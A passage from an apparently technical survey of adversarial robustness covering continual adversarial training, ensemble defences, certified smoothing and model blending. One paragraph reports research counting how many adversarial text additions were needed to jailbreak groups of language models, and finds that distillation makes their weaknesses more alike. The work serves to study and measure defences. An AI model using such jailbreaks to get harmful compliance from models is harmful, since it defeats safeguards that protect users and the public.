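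Their explanation concerns how far training moves the weights. Let R_p and R_q be the average losses under attacks p and q, and R_avg the mean of the two. The network has trained on p and arrived at weights θ₁. Training on q then moves the weights by Δθ. Near θ₁, the effect on the average loss has an approximate upper limit:

change in R_avg ≲ − ‖∇R_avg‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · cos ψ + ½ λ ‖Δθ‖²

Here ψ is the angle between the gradient of R_avg and the gradient of R_q. If it is small, training on q also lowers the average loss. The number λ measures the sharpest curvature of R_avg around θ₁. The first term is the benefit of moving, which grows in proportion to the distance. The second is the possible harm, which grows with the square of the distance. The benefit is sure to outweigh the harm as long as ψ is below 90 degrees and

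‖Δθ‖ < 2 ‖∇R_avg‖ cos ψ / λ

For example, if the gradient has length 1, cos ψ is 0.5 and λ is 10, the safe distance is 0.1. A move of 0.05 lowers the average loss by at least 0.0125, but a move of 0.2 could raise it by as much as 0.1. The longer move could also lower the loss, because staying within the safe distance is sufficient but not necessary for the loss to fall.

The same reasoning shows why forgetting can start slowly and then accelerate. If the network has fully trained on p, R_p is at a minimum and its gradient is close to zero. The gradient of the average then comes almost entirely from q, so small steps along q's gradient lower the average at first. R_p rises with the square of the distance moved, so a move twice as long raises it about four times as much. This supports the conclusion of Wang and colleagues that sequential fine-tuning fails mainly because the weights drift too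 far. However, the analysis holds only close to the starting weights, and ten epochs of training can move a network well outside that region.

One remedy for this forgetting is to switch between attacks throughout training, choosing one at each update, instead of finishing with one before starting the next. A multi-armed bandit algorithm makes the choice. It treats the attacks like slot machines with unknown payouts, sometimes picking the best one so far and sometimes trying the others. An attack's reward is the recent fall in the network's loss under that attack, plus a share of any change in the losses under other attacks. This way, updates on one attack have little time to move the weights far before updates on another move them in a different direction.

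On CIFAR-10 this raised the weighted average robust accuracy from 33.51% to 51.79%. Choosing attacks at random gave 51.41%, and rotating through them in a fixed order gave 51.23%, so nearly all the benefit on this dataset came from frequent switching. The choice of attack mattered more on SVHN, where the three methods scored 57.76%, 55.91% and 53.03% respectively. All three need access to every attack throughout training, so a defender who can no longer generate an old attack needs a substitute for it.

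### Replay without stored images

Zhou and Hua propose a substitute called AIR (Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay), which stores no old images. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the network from before the new attack and uses it as a teacher. Training the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs is called self-distillation. The old network's answers carry information about its earlier defences, but only if the defender asks about suitable images. AIR makes those images out of the new attack's images:

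1. The network trains on the new attack in the usual way.
2. AIR adds random noise to the new attacked images, then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases them. This breaks up the pattern that the new attack created. A penalty keeps the new network's outputs on these images close to the old network's.
3. AIR blends random pairs of attacked images, giving the first a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, and applies the same penalty. The blends fill in the space between classes and between attacks.
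4. A further penalty brings together the new network's outputs for each attacked image and its noisy copy, so that it treats different alterations of a picture alike.

The total loss is

L_AT + λ₁ (L_noise + L_blend) + λ₂ L_match

where L_AT is the adversarial training loss from step 1, the other terms are the penalties from steps 2 to 4, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights.

AIR relies on the idea that all attacked versions of a picture lie close to the original, so noisy copies of one attack's images also cover part of the region where another attack's images lie. Zhou and Hua support this with a plot of the network's internal features. FGSM and PGD images of the same class share a cluster under AIR. Under ordinary training they form separate clusters, and learning a new cluster disturbs the old one.

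In the PGD-then-FGSM sequence, AIR raised the final PGD accuracy from 17.14% to 43.00%, slightly above the 42.56% from training on both attacks together. Accuracy under FGSM, the newer attack, fell from 60.24% to 52.26%. Older techniques did worse. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, left PGD accuracy at 24.44%. Keeping the learned features fixed kept PGD accuracy at 42.51%, but it learned new attacks badly, reaching only 30.90% under PGD in the sequence from clean images to PGD.

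The main tests use only two or three stages, and FGSM and PGD search the same set of changes. Noise around an ℓ∞ image probably covers much less of what a spatial attack can do. Zhou and Hua also assume that the attack's identity is known at test time, which it would not be in practice.

### Storing images or their features

A more direct method is to keep some of the old attacked images. SSEAT, the method in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), stores 1,000 images. To choose them, it makes several versions of each image with different colours, slants or missing patches, and checks how often the network gives them the same class. If nine of ten versions get the same class, the image's uncertainty is 0.1. SSEAT sorts the images by uncertainty and picks them at even intervals, so the memory contains both typical examples and ones close to the boundary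 between classes. During the next stage, the network trains on the stored images along with the new ones, and a penalty keeps its outputs on the stored images close to those of the previous network.

After learning five attacks in sequence on CIFAR-10, SSEAT had a clean accuracy of 81.92%, compared with 60.52% for the same training without stored images and the penalty. Accuracy under attack improved less, by between three and seven points. Either the stored images or the penalty alone gave most of the improvement in clean accuracy.

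All of these tests were black-box, and they look easy. When the PGD attacks were enlarged from the usual 8/255 to 32/255, SSEAT's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, to 76.7%. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench reaches 73.71% at 8/255 in a white-box test. The results are useful for comparing SSEAT with its own baseline, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the network. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that storing images can also raise privacy concerns.

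Some of the same researchers later addressed a harder problem, in which the defender gets only a few images of each new attack. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three techniques. Before any attack arrives, a margin loss pushes clean images away from the decision boundaries, which leaves room for attacked images on the correct side. After each stage, the method stores a statistical description of the attacked images instead of the images themselves. A balancing loss steers updates so that no single earlier attack dominates.

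The stored description is a Gaussian mixture model. A network turns each image into a list of features before it assigns a class, and the features of attacked images from one class form one or more clouds. A mixture model records the centre, spread and relative size of several clouds. In later stages, the defender draws artificial features from these clouds and trains the network to give them the correct class. The centre of a single cloud might fall in an empty region between two groups of images, although using one cloud per class would be simpler. In the supplementary materials, the average distance from real attacked features under FGSM was 0.87 for features drawn from mixtures and 1.42 for those drawn from single clouds. Under AutoAttack, the distances were 1.05 and 1.74.

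One likely weakness is that the features come from an older version of the network. As later training changes the weights, the same image produces different features, and the stored clouds go out of date. Replayed features also pass through only the last part of the network, so they cannot directly protect the earlier layers.

The supplementary materials compare this method with SSEAT on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, using sequences of five and ten attacks. The ten-attack test uses ten images per class at each stage.

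| Sequence | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks | SSEAT | 51.14% | 25.94–36.28% |
| Five attacks | Few-shot method | 62.18% | 30.54–41.08% |
| Ten attacks | SSEAT | 40.16% | 19.81–23.14% |
| Ten attacks | Few-shot method | 50.26% | 24.91–28.33% |

The few-shot method is better on every measure, by about ten points on clean images and usually four to six under attack. With ten attacks instead of five, however, its clean accuracy is twelve points lower and its PGD accuracy falls from 34.82% to 26.44%. Rearranging the five attacks changed its scores by less than two and a half points, a smaller effect than in Zhou and Hua's experiments.

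Other results in the supplementary materials cast doubt on the strength of the attacks. Accuracy under PGD with 50 steps is 55.78% at 16/255 but only 27.66% at 8/255, although a larger perturbation limit should make a competent attack stronger. Swapped labels could explain this, but not why accuracy is also higher with 50 steps than with 20 at both limits. On CIFAR-10, the method scores 70.77% under AutoAttack and 68.43% under CW, a single attack that should be weaker than AutoAttack's combination of attacks. A likely reason for these results is that the test images were not optimised against the final network.

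### Limiting how far an attack moves the output

If the defender knows how the old attacks work, it can generate fresh examples at any time. Dai and colleagues make this assumption in 2025 and add a penalty that makes the network less sensitive to attacks in general. The penalty acts on the logits, the raw scores that a network gives each class before turning them into probabilities. Write h(x) for the logits of image x, C₁(x) and C₂(x) for the changes that two attacks permit, and L₁ and L₂ for the network's average losses under them, with L₁ the larger. Their theorem says that, with high probability,

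L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average over n images of [ max over x′ in C₁(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ + max over x′ in C₂(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ] + D

M is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit. D accounts for the finite sample and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The proof has three steps. First, for any image, the two losses differ by at most M times the distance between the two attacked outputs. Second, by the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of each attacked output's distance from the clean output, which is the sum in the brackets. Third, a standard result on averages extends the bound from the sample to all images.

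So if neither attack can move the logits far, the network must do about equally well under both. A similar inequality limits the gap between the loss under the worse of the two attacks and the loss on clean images. The defender therefore minimises

loss on attacked images + λ · average of [ max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ]

where C(x) contains the changes that the current training attack permits. This resembles TRADES, but it measures the distance between logits instead of between probabilities.

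The theorem compares two attacks on one network, so it does not directly address forgetting, which is a difference between the network before and after fine-tuning under the same attack. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their theory, which leaves experiments as the support for the penalty.

With the penalty, ℓ2 accuracy fell from 69.84% to 62.22% after training on StAdv, compared with a fall from 69.70% to 45.45% without it. In the next stage, StAdv accuracy fell from 61.50% to 47.33% with the penalty, compared with a fall from 54.50% to 11.17% without it. The penalty slowed forgetting but did not stop it, and StAdv accuracy was down to 25.77% after training on the fourth attack.

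Dai and colleagues then added replay, using a method from Croce and Hein that picks one known attack for each batch of images, with a probability proportional to the network's recent loss under that attack. They also tried a slower method that runs every known attack on every image and trains on the worst result. The table gives the accuracy after all four stages, in per cent.

| Attacks used in fine-tuning | Penalty | Clean | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Union of all four |
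|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | No | 90.41 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 2.49 |
| Newest only | Yes | 90.45 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 19.20 |
| One known attack per batch | No | 86.64 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 29.44 |
| One known attack per batch | Yes | 87.62 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 34.92 |
| Worst known attack per image | No | 83.64 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 36.02 |

Replay reduced forgetting more than the penalty did. Using both brought robust accuracy to within about a point of the slow method's, with clean accuracy four points higher.

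Much of the penalty's benefit appears before the network trains on any new attack. After the first stage, when the network had trained only on ℓ2 attacks, the penalty raised union accuracy over all four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.74 points. Three more stages with replay added less than four points of union accuracy. Without replay, fine-tuning on each new attack alone lowered it to 19.20%, so leaving the penalised network unchanged after the first stage would have given better worst-case protection.

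In a broader test on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 144 pairs of an initial and a new attack. The penalty improved union accuracy for most pairs, in one case by 8.66 points. Estimating how sensitive the logits are takes less computation with random noise than with attacks. Penalties based on noise helped in initial training but often lowered union accuracy during fine-tuning, so the defender has to compute actual attacks at that stage.

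### What one set of weights seems unable to do

Replay largely prevents forgetting in these CIFAR-10 experiments. Union accuracy is 34.92% with replay and the penalty, compared with 2.49% with neither and 37.44% for the best network trained on all four attacks from the start. Training from scratch also did better than fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette.

But forgetting cannot explain why 37.44% is still low, because that network never stopped training on any of the attacks. Resisting different attacks seems to require different values for the same weights. A network that trained only on ℓ∞ attacks was 50.98% accurate under them, in a slightly easier test. In the four-attack sequence, every fine-tuned network with over 50% accuracy under StAdv had at most 38% under ℓ∞. That alone kept their union accuracy from exceeding 38%.

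It is unclear whether the conflict is permanent. Wang and colleagues cite a theory that some sets of perturbations are mutually exclusive, so that under fixed training conditions a gain against one attack means a loss against another. Another possible cause is that the network is too small. Dai and colleagues note that robust networks need more capacity than ordinary ones, and may need still more with each new attack. They suggest adding parameters during fine-tuning, for example in small modules called adapters. In defences against a single attack, more and better training data raised both clean and robust accuracy. It might also ease this conflict, but none of these experiments tested that.

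At the sizes tested so far, a single network with shared weights has not matched specialised networks on several different attacks at once, even when every attack was available throughout training. A defender with only a few images of each old attack is in an even weaker position. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* and other work on separate experts propose giving each attack some weights of its own, which could reduce both forgetting and competition between attacks for the same weights.

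## Whether several models are harder to fool than one

The simplest ensembles average the predictions of models that all do the same job, or take a vote among them. Any extra robustness has to come from the models failing on different images. These ensembles have no gate for an attacker to fool, and they don't pair a robust model with a more accurate one.

### What a vote can gain

Suppose an attack fools each of three models on 40% of images, and the ensemble gets an image wrong when at least two models do. If the failures are independent, exactly two models fail on 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 28.8% of images and all three fail on 0.4³ = 6.4%. The ensemble is therefore wrong on 35.2% of images, less than five points better than a single model. If all three models always fail on the same images, the ensemble is wrong on 40%, the same as a single model.

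A majority vote of three models can be wrong more or less often than each model alone, depending on how their failures overlap. Suppose an attack fools each model on 40% of images. If all three failed together on 10% of images and exactly one failed on each of the others, the vote would be wrong on only 10%. If exactly two failed whenever any did, the vote would be wrong on 60%. With independent failures, nine such models would bring the error down to 26.7%, but only because each is right more than half the time. If instead the attack fooled each of three independent models on 60% of images, the majority would fail on 64.8%.

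These sums apply when the altered images are fixed, as they would be if the attacker had prepared them on another model. An attacker who knows the members can choose each change to work against all of them. An averaging ensemble is in effect one large network, so PGD can follow the gradient of its averaged output. If one change to an image fools only one member, another permitted change may fool two.

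Independence would be more reassuring if the 40% counted every image on which some permitted change fools the model. The vote could then fail on at most 35.2% of images, because it fails only when at least two members are fooled. But such independence is unlikely, since an image that closely resembles another class is probably hard for every model. The limit also doesn't hold when the ensemble averages probabilities, because one fooled member can outweigh two correct ones. If two members give the correct class 0.55 and a wrong class 0.45, while the third gives the correct class 0.05 and the wrong class 0.95, the average favours the wrong class by 0.62 to 0.38.

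### Transferability and diversity

An attack transfers when a change made to fool one model also fools another. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, define the transferability rate from model F to model G as

the probability that G misclassifies the altered image, given that both models classify the clean image correctly and the change fools F

If an attack on model F fools it on 500 images that F and G both classify correctly when clean, and 300 of the altered images also fool G, the transfer rate from F to G is 60%. For defence, an ensemble is diverse if attacks on one member rarely transfer to the others. Two networks with quite different weights can still share most of their weaknesses.

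Four methods from 2019 to 2021 train ensembles for diversity, and newer work still uses them for comparison:

- ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) encourages members to disagree about the wrong classes. Given a picture of a cat, all members should prefer "cat", but one might rank "dog" second and another "frog".
- GAL (gradient alignment loss) penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions, so that a step that harms one does less harm to another.
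- TRS (transferability reduced smooth) also keeps the gradients dissimilar, and makes each member's loss change more smoothly around an image.
- DVERGE finds the fragile features that each member relies on and trains the other members not to depend on them.

Dissimilar gradients make a joint attack less efficient but don't prevent it. If two members have perpendicular gradients of length 1, a small step halfway between the two directions raises each member's loss at 1/√2, or 71%, of the rate of a step aimed at that member alone. With three perpendicular gradients, the share is 1/√3, or 58%. To block a small joint step completely, the gradients would have to oppose each other, so that raising one member's loss lowered another's.

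### Ensemble defences that failed when researchers re-tested them

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked, and all three failed. The first compares a network's outputs for the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the outputs disagree. The second takes a vote among a general classifier and specialists that each handle some of the classes. The third rejects an image if any of three separate detectors flags it. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the image changes that fooled each defence, with a dash where the paper gives no figure for a combination's individual parts.

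| Combined defence | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer colours and smoothing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Fewer colours and smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists and general classifier | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The combinations did make attacks harder. The vote raised the necessary change by 81% and the detectors raised it by about 60%, but the changes stayed too small to notice. A length of 0.18 is also well below the limit of 0.5 that CIFAR-10 tests now commonly use. (In the second row the whole looks weaker than one of its parts, presumably because the attack on the part had not found the smallest change.)

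The detectors added so little to each other partly because evasive changes transferred between them. Changes that evaded one detector also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair and the direction. For one pair, the rate was 96% in one direction and 21% in the other.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued that every proposed defence needs a test against an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used such attacks to circumvent thirteen published defences, including ADP and EMPIR, an ensemble of networks that compute at different numerical precisions. They traced ADP's problem to how the original tests searched for adversarial examples. Such a search can fail if it uses an unsuitable method or too few steps. Another defence, based on error-correcting codes, appeared strong because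 of a final calculation that had no mathematical effect but made the gradients numerically unstable. The defence failed once they removed that calculation.

*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about ensembles that classify differently transformed copies of an image. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) found that ensembles of malware, intrusion and spam detectors were not reliably more robust against adaptive attackers either.

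Ensemble Everything Everywhere (2024) builds an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives copies of the image at several resolutions with random noise added, and several of its layers each make a prediction. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by adjusting the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then taking the third-highest score for each class. The paper reports robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

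In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its designers' released code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset, with changes of up to 8/255.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

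The cause was gradient masking. The random noise and CrossMax made the loss surface so spiky that gradients gave an attacker little guidance. Attacks that accounted for both did far better. An existing check could have revealed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues ran it by modifying the network so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack passed only 60% of the tests.

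Their first re-test had its own bug, which allowed changes ten times too large. One of the defence's designers found it, and the table gives the corrected results. The re-test didn't cover the larger, adversarially trained versions for which the designers claimed higher scores, because those models weren't public.

### Training members to settle close votes

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, September 2025) introduced collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which concentrates on images where the ensemble's members disagree. In an ensemble of models a, b and c, model a has the deciding vote when b is right and c is wrong, but it can rarely change the result when b and c are both right or both wrong.

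CEAT makes attacked images by running PGD on the averaged output of the whole ensemble, then trains each member on them separately. Let h_b and h_c be the probabilities that b and c give to the correct class. For a clean image x, its attacked version x′ and the correct label y, the loss for model a is

ordinary loss on x′ + μ · exp(μ |h_b(x′) − h_c(x′)|) · |f_a(x′) − f_a(x)|² + λ · exp(λ |h_b(x) − h_c(x)|) · |f_a(x) − y|²

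The second term penalises a for changing its output under attack, and the third penalises it for errors on the clean image. Both penalties grow as b and c diverge. With μ = 5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 multiply the penalty on attacked images by e³, or about 20. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 multiply it by 1.6.

Li and colleagues compared CEAT with adversarially trained versions of the older methods, and with LAFED and FASTEN, later methods designed to make the members' internal features differ. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

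| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% / 36.05% | 60.01% / 15.81% |
| GAL | 79.64% / 34.70% | 57.53% / 15.96% |
| TRS | 80.38% / 39.06% | 53.98% / 18.11% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% / 44.27% | 54.67% / 18.88% |
| LAFED | 86.94% / 46.04% | 59.27% / 21.53% |
| FASTEN | 81.21% / 47.71% | 53.87% / 22.32% |
| CEAT, λ = 5, μ = 1 | 89.14% / 46.74% | 63.90% / 24.16% |
| CEAT, λ = 1, μ = 5 | 85.74% / 51.75% | 59.90% / 27.72% |

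CEAT improves on the older ensembles but still has a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, moving the emphasis from clean to attacked images lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 5.0 points. Adding CEAT's penalties to ADP, GAL and TRS raised their robust accuracy by between 6.7 and 9.5 points and changed their clean accuracy by between −1.1 and +2.8 points.

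The comparison includes no single network, so it can't show that three models are better than one of the same total size. On RobustBench, the single WideResNet-70-16 trained on the standard CIFAR-10 images in 2020 has robust accuracy over five points higher than the second CEAT ensemble, with almost the same clean accuracy. This second comparison is rough because the WideResNet is very large and was trained with a different recipe.

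### Why smoother members can be less diverse

A model is smooth if a small change to its input can change its output only slightly. The Lipschitz constant L measures this, since the output moves by at most L times the distance the input moves. Lowering L generally makes a single network harder to attack, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found a drawback to using smooth networks in ensembles. When they trained sets of three networks with progressively lower limits on L, each network became more robust alone, but attacks transferred between them more often.

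They offer an inequality as a partial explanation. If two models' losses both have Lipschitz constant L, and an attack on F moves images by at most ε, then on those attacked images

difference between the models' average losses ≤ 2Lε + difference between their average losses on clean images

As L falls, the two models must respond more similarly to the same altered images. This doesn't prove that transfer must rise, because a smooth model's loss also increases less under attack. The experiments provide the main support.

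LOTOS is a training method meant to keep the smoothness while restoring the diversity. Each layer of a network amplifies some directions of change more than others. LOTOS finds the direction that a layer in one member amplifies most, and penalises the corresponding layer in every other member for responding strongly to it. A change aimed at one member's most sensitive direction then affects the others less. In convolutional layers, the usual kind in image classifiers, suppressing this one direction provably limits the response to similar ones too. Penalising only the first layer worked nearly as well as penalising every layer, so the method adds little computation.

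The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of different sizes, under attacks prepared on separately trained networks.

| Training | One model | Three models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Smooth | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

An ensemble of nine ordinary networks scored less than one point higher than a single network, presumably because the nine shared so many weaknesses that averaging corrected almost nothing. Adding members helped only when training made the networks differ from one another.

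The gains were smaller in the main comparison, which used networks with batch normalisation, a common component that makes smoothness harder to control. An ordinary ensemble of three had 95.3% clean accuracy and 30.3% robust accuracy. Smoothing changed these to 94.7% and 35.2%, and LOTOS to 94.6% and 36.3%. Combining LOTOS with TRS raised robust accuracy from 30.8% to 41.5% on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, the combination raised robust accuracy by 8.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by six. In ensembles of adversarially trained networks, LOTOS raised robust accuracy only from 60.1% to 61.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 92.7%.

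None of these tests attacked a whole ensemble directly. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove claims of robustness below about 50%. The 45.1% shows that LOTOS reduces transfer, but an attacker who optimises against all nine members could succeed much more often.

### Guarantees for a whole ensemble

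A certified defence avoids this uncertainty by proving that no change below a certain size can alter its answer. Randomised smoothing does this by classifying many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returning the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can remove only a limited share of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class receives at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the answer is safe against every ℓ2 change shorter than

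R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, a 90% share gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% share gives 1.16. The system estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, June 2026) applies this procedure to an ensemble of five networks. Each network trains with a different noise level and learns from a teacher network's probabilities for all classes instead of the correct label alone. The paper tries two ways of combining the networks' answers. One gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy on a validation set. The other takes the geometric median, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the networks' answers, so that one extreme answer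 has little influence.

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a system is guaranteed to classify correctly under any perturbation within a given radius. The table gives it as a percentage for CIFAR-10. SWEEN is an earlier smoothed ensemble. The median version of CEAR shown here uses the same noise level for all members.

| System | σ = 0.25, radius 0 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | σ = 1, radius 0 | σ = 1, radius 1 |
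|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76 | 37 | 42 | 11 |
| SWEEN | 77 | 46 | 43 | 16 |
| CEAR, median | 79 | 51 | 47 | 16 |
| CEAR, weighted | 76 | 49 | 47 | 20 |

These gains are the most reliable for any ensemble of this kind because they don't depend on how hard anyone tried to attack it. Averaging several networks probably helps because it makes the answer steadier under noise, which raises p. But larger guarantees need more noise, and at σ = 1 even the best ensemble correctly classifies fewer than half of the images. The guarantees also cover only ℓ2 changes.

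Sadig and colleagues also report clean accuracies of 75.0% for the single network, 80.2% for SWEEN, 84.6% for the median version of CEAR, and 81.0% for the weighted version. In the same comparison, ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.03 succeeded 96.56% of the time against the single network and 46.00% of the time against weighted CEAR. This difference is little evidence that the ensemble is harder to fool, because they attacked the single network directly but targeted only one ensemble member at a time.

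### How alike the weaknesses of different models are

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) measures how many different attacks it takes to defeat a group of models. The score is the smallest number of altered versions of an input that together fool a chosen share of the group, divided by the number of models. If it takes two altered images to fool 17 of 20 models, the score for a share of 85% is 0.1. A low score means the models have many weaknesses in common. The count matters for voting because an ensemble receives only one version of an image at a time. If no single version fools half the members, the majority is right.

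One experiment compared three groups of 20 classifiers trained on MNIST. The classifiers in the first group differed only in their random starting weights, those in the second also differed in training data and settings, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. Fooling the third group required the largest number of distinct attacks, and the group kept this advantage as larger changes to the images were permitted. Part of the advantage may come from stronger individual models, since a model that resists every attack raises the score. The third group also had the highest average clean accuracy (99.2%, against 98.0% and 98.3%).

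A second experiment separates shared weaknesses from individual ones more clearly. Twenty varied classifiers were trained further on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single teacher network. Substantially fewer attacks were then needed to fool 85% of the group, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. CEAR's members also learn from teacher networks, which might undo some of the diversity that their different noise levels create.

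The image experiments cover only MNIST, so they don't show how much current photo classifiers have in common. For current language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues counted how many different pieces of added text it took to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. The average was 5.4 for a group of eight models from five developers and 3.3 for a less varied group of six. After both groups were trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the averages fell to 4.1 and 3.1. Further training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lowered them to 3.8 and 1.7.

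## Blending an accurate model with a robust one

Another kind of ensemble gives two models different jobs. An ordinary classifier provides clean accuracy, and an adversarially trained one provides robustness. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combine the two with a weighted average. For each class i,

mixed probability = (1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x)

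where g is the accurate model, h is the robust one, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Both models can come ready-made, and the blend needs no further training.

Blending the two models can work even though a white-box attack usually reduces an ordinary classifier's accuracy to about zero. The accurate model's probabilities can never be more than 1, which limits the harm it can do.

### When the robust model prevails

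Suppose the robust model gives the correct class y the highest probability even under attack. The blend prefers y to another class i if

(1 − α)(g_y − gᵢ) + α(h_y − hᵢ) > 0

At worst, the attacker makes the accurate model certain of i, so that g_y − gᵢ = −1. The condition then becomes

h_y − hᵢ > (1 − α) / α

The robust model's margin is its probability for its first choice minus its probability for the runner-up. If this margin stays above (1 − α)/α for every permitted change to the image, none of those changes can alter the blend's answer, whatever the accurate model outputs.

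With α = 0.5, the required margin is 1, so the robust model would have to be completely certain. The required margin falls to one third at α = 0.75 and one ninth at α = 0.9. Below α = 0.5, it exceeds 1, which is impossible. At α = 0.4, for example, an accurate model that is certain of a wrong class gives that class 0.6, and the robust model can add at most 0.4 to the correct one. The blend may still classify some attacked images correctly, but only where the accurate model is not too confident in a wrong class.

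The same threshold determines when the accurate model can correct the robust one. For example, when α = 0.75, the threshold is one third. On an attacked picture of a cat, the accurate model gives "dog" a probability of 1, while the robust model gives "cat" 0.65 and "dog" 0.25. The blend gives "cat" 0.49 and "dog" 0.44. On a clean picture of another cat, the accurate model gives "cat" a probability of 1, while the robust model gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.3. The blend gives "cat" 0.475 and "dog" 0.375. It is right both times because the robust model's margin is above the threshold when that model is right (0.4) and below it when that model is wrong (0.2).

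A good blend therefore needs a robust model that is more confident when it classifies attacked images correctly than when it misclassifies clean ones. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its median margin was 0.933 on correctly classified attacked images and 0.378 on misclassified clean images. A blend with α = 0.6 has a threshold of 0.67, which lies between the two. But the groups overlap. The average margin on the correctly classified attacked images was only 0.768, so some had much smaller margins, and a blend can misclassify those.

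The argument depends on mixing probabilities rather than raw scores (logits), which have no upper limit. An attacker could raise a wrong class's score to 50 points above the correct one's in the accurate model, while the robust model scores the correct class 3 points higher. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the wrong class gains 5 points and the correct class gains 2.7, so the blend picks the wrong class. Mixing probabilities also gave the better trade-off in experiments, and a constant weight did better than three formulas that adjusted it using the models' gradients.

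### What the fixed mixture achieved

In tests on three pairs of models, the mixture halved the robust model's clean error and kept 80% of its robust accuracy. Two tests used ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, and the third used ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. For a robust network with 83.5% clean and 45.6% robust accuracy, the same changes would give about 92% clean and 36% robust accuracy. The attacks were PGD with 10 or 20 steps, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so the 36% is probably too high.

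The longer paper that followed, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), compares fixed mixtures with single networks trained for a compromise. It blends an undefended network with one trained by TRADES with β at 6. At intermediate levels of clean accuracy, the blend was clearly more robust than TRADES networks trained with β at 0.1 and 0.3. It only matched IAAT, which varies the size of the training attack for each image, at 89.19% clean and 53.73% robust accuracy under PGD. Changing α can also move the blend to about 92.5% clean and 50% robust accuracy, whereas changing the compromise with TRADES requires training another network.

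If the robust model comes with a certificate, the blend has one too, but for smaller changes. For a robust model based on randomised smoothing with noise σ, the safe ℓ2 radius is

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(α h_y) − Φ⁻¹(α h_r + 1 − α) ]

where h_r is the runner-up's probability. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the robust model alone is safe up to a radius of 0.82. At α = 0.75, the blend is safe only up to 0.28. Bai and colleagues compared such blends with a smoothed model that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy. With this formula, the simpler model could certify more images. A looser formula, which needs only a limit on how fast the robust model's probabilities change, favoured the blend at large radii and the simpler model at small ones.

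### Choosing the weight for each image

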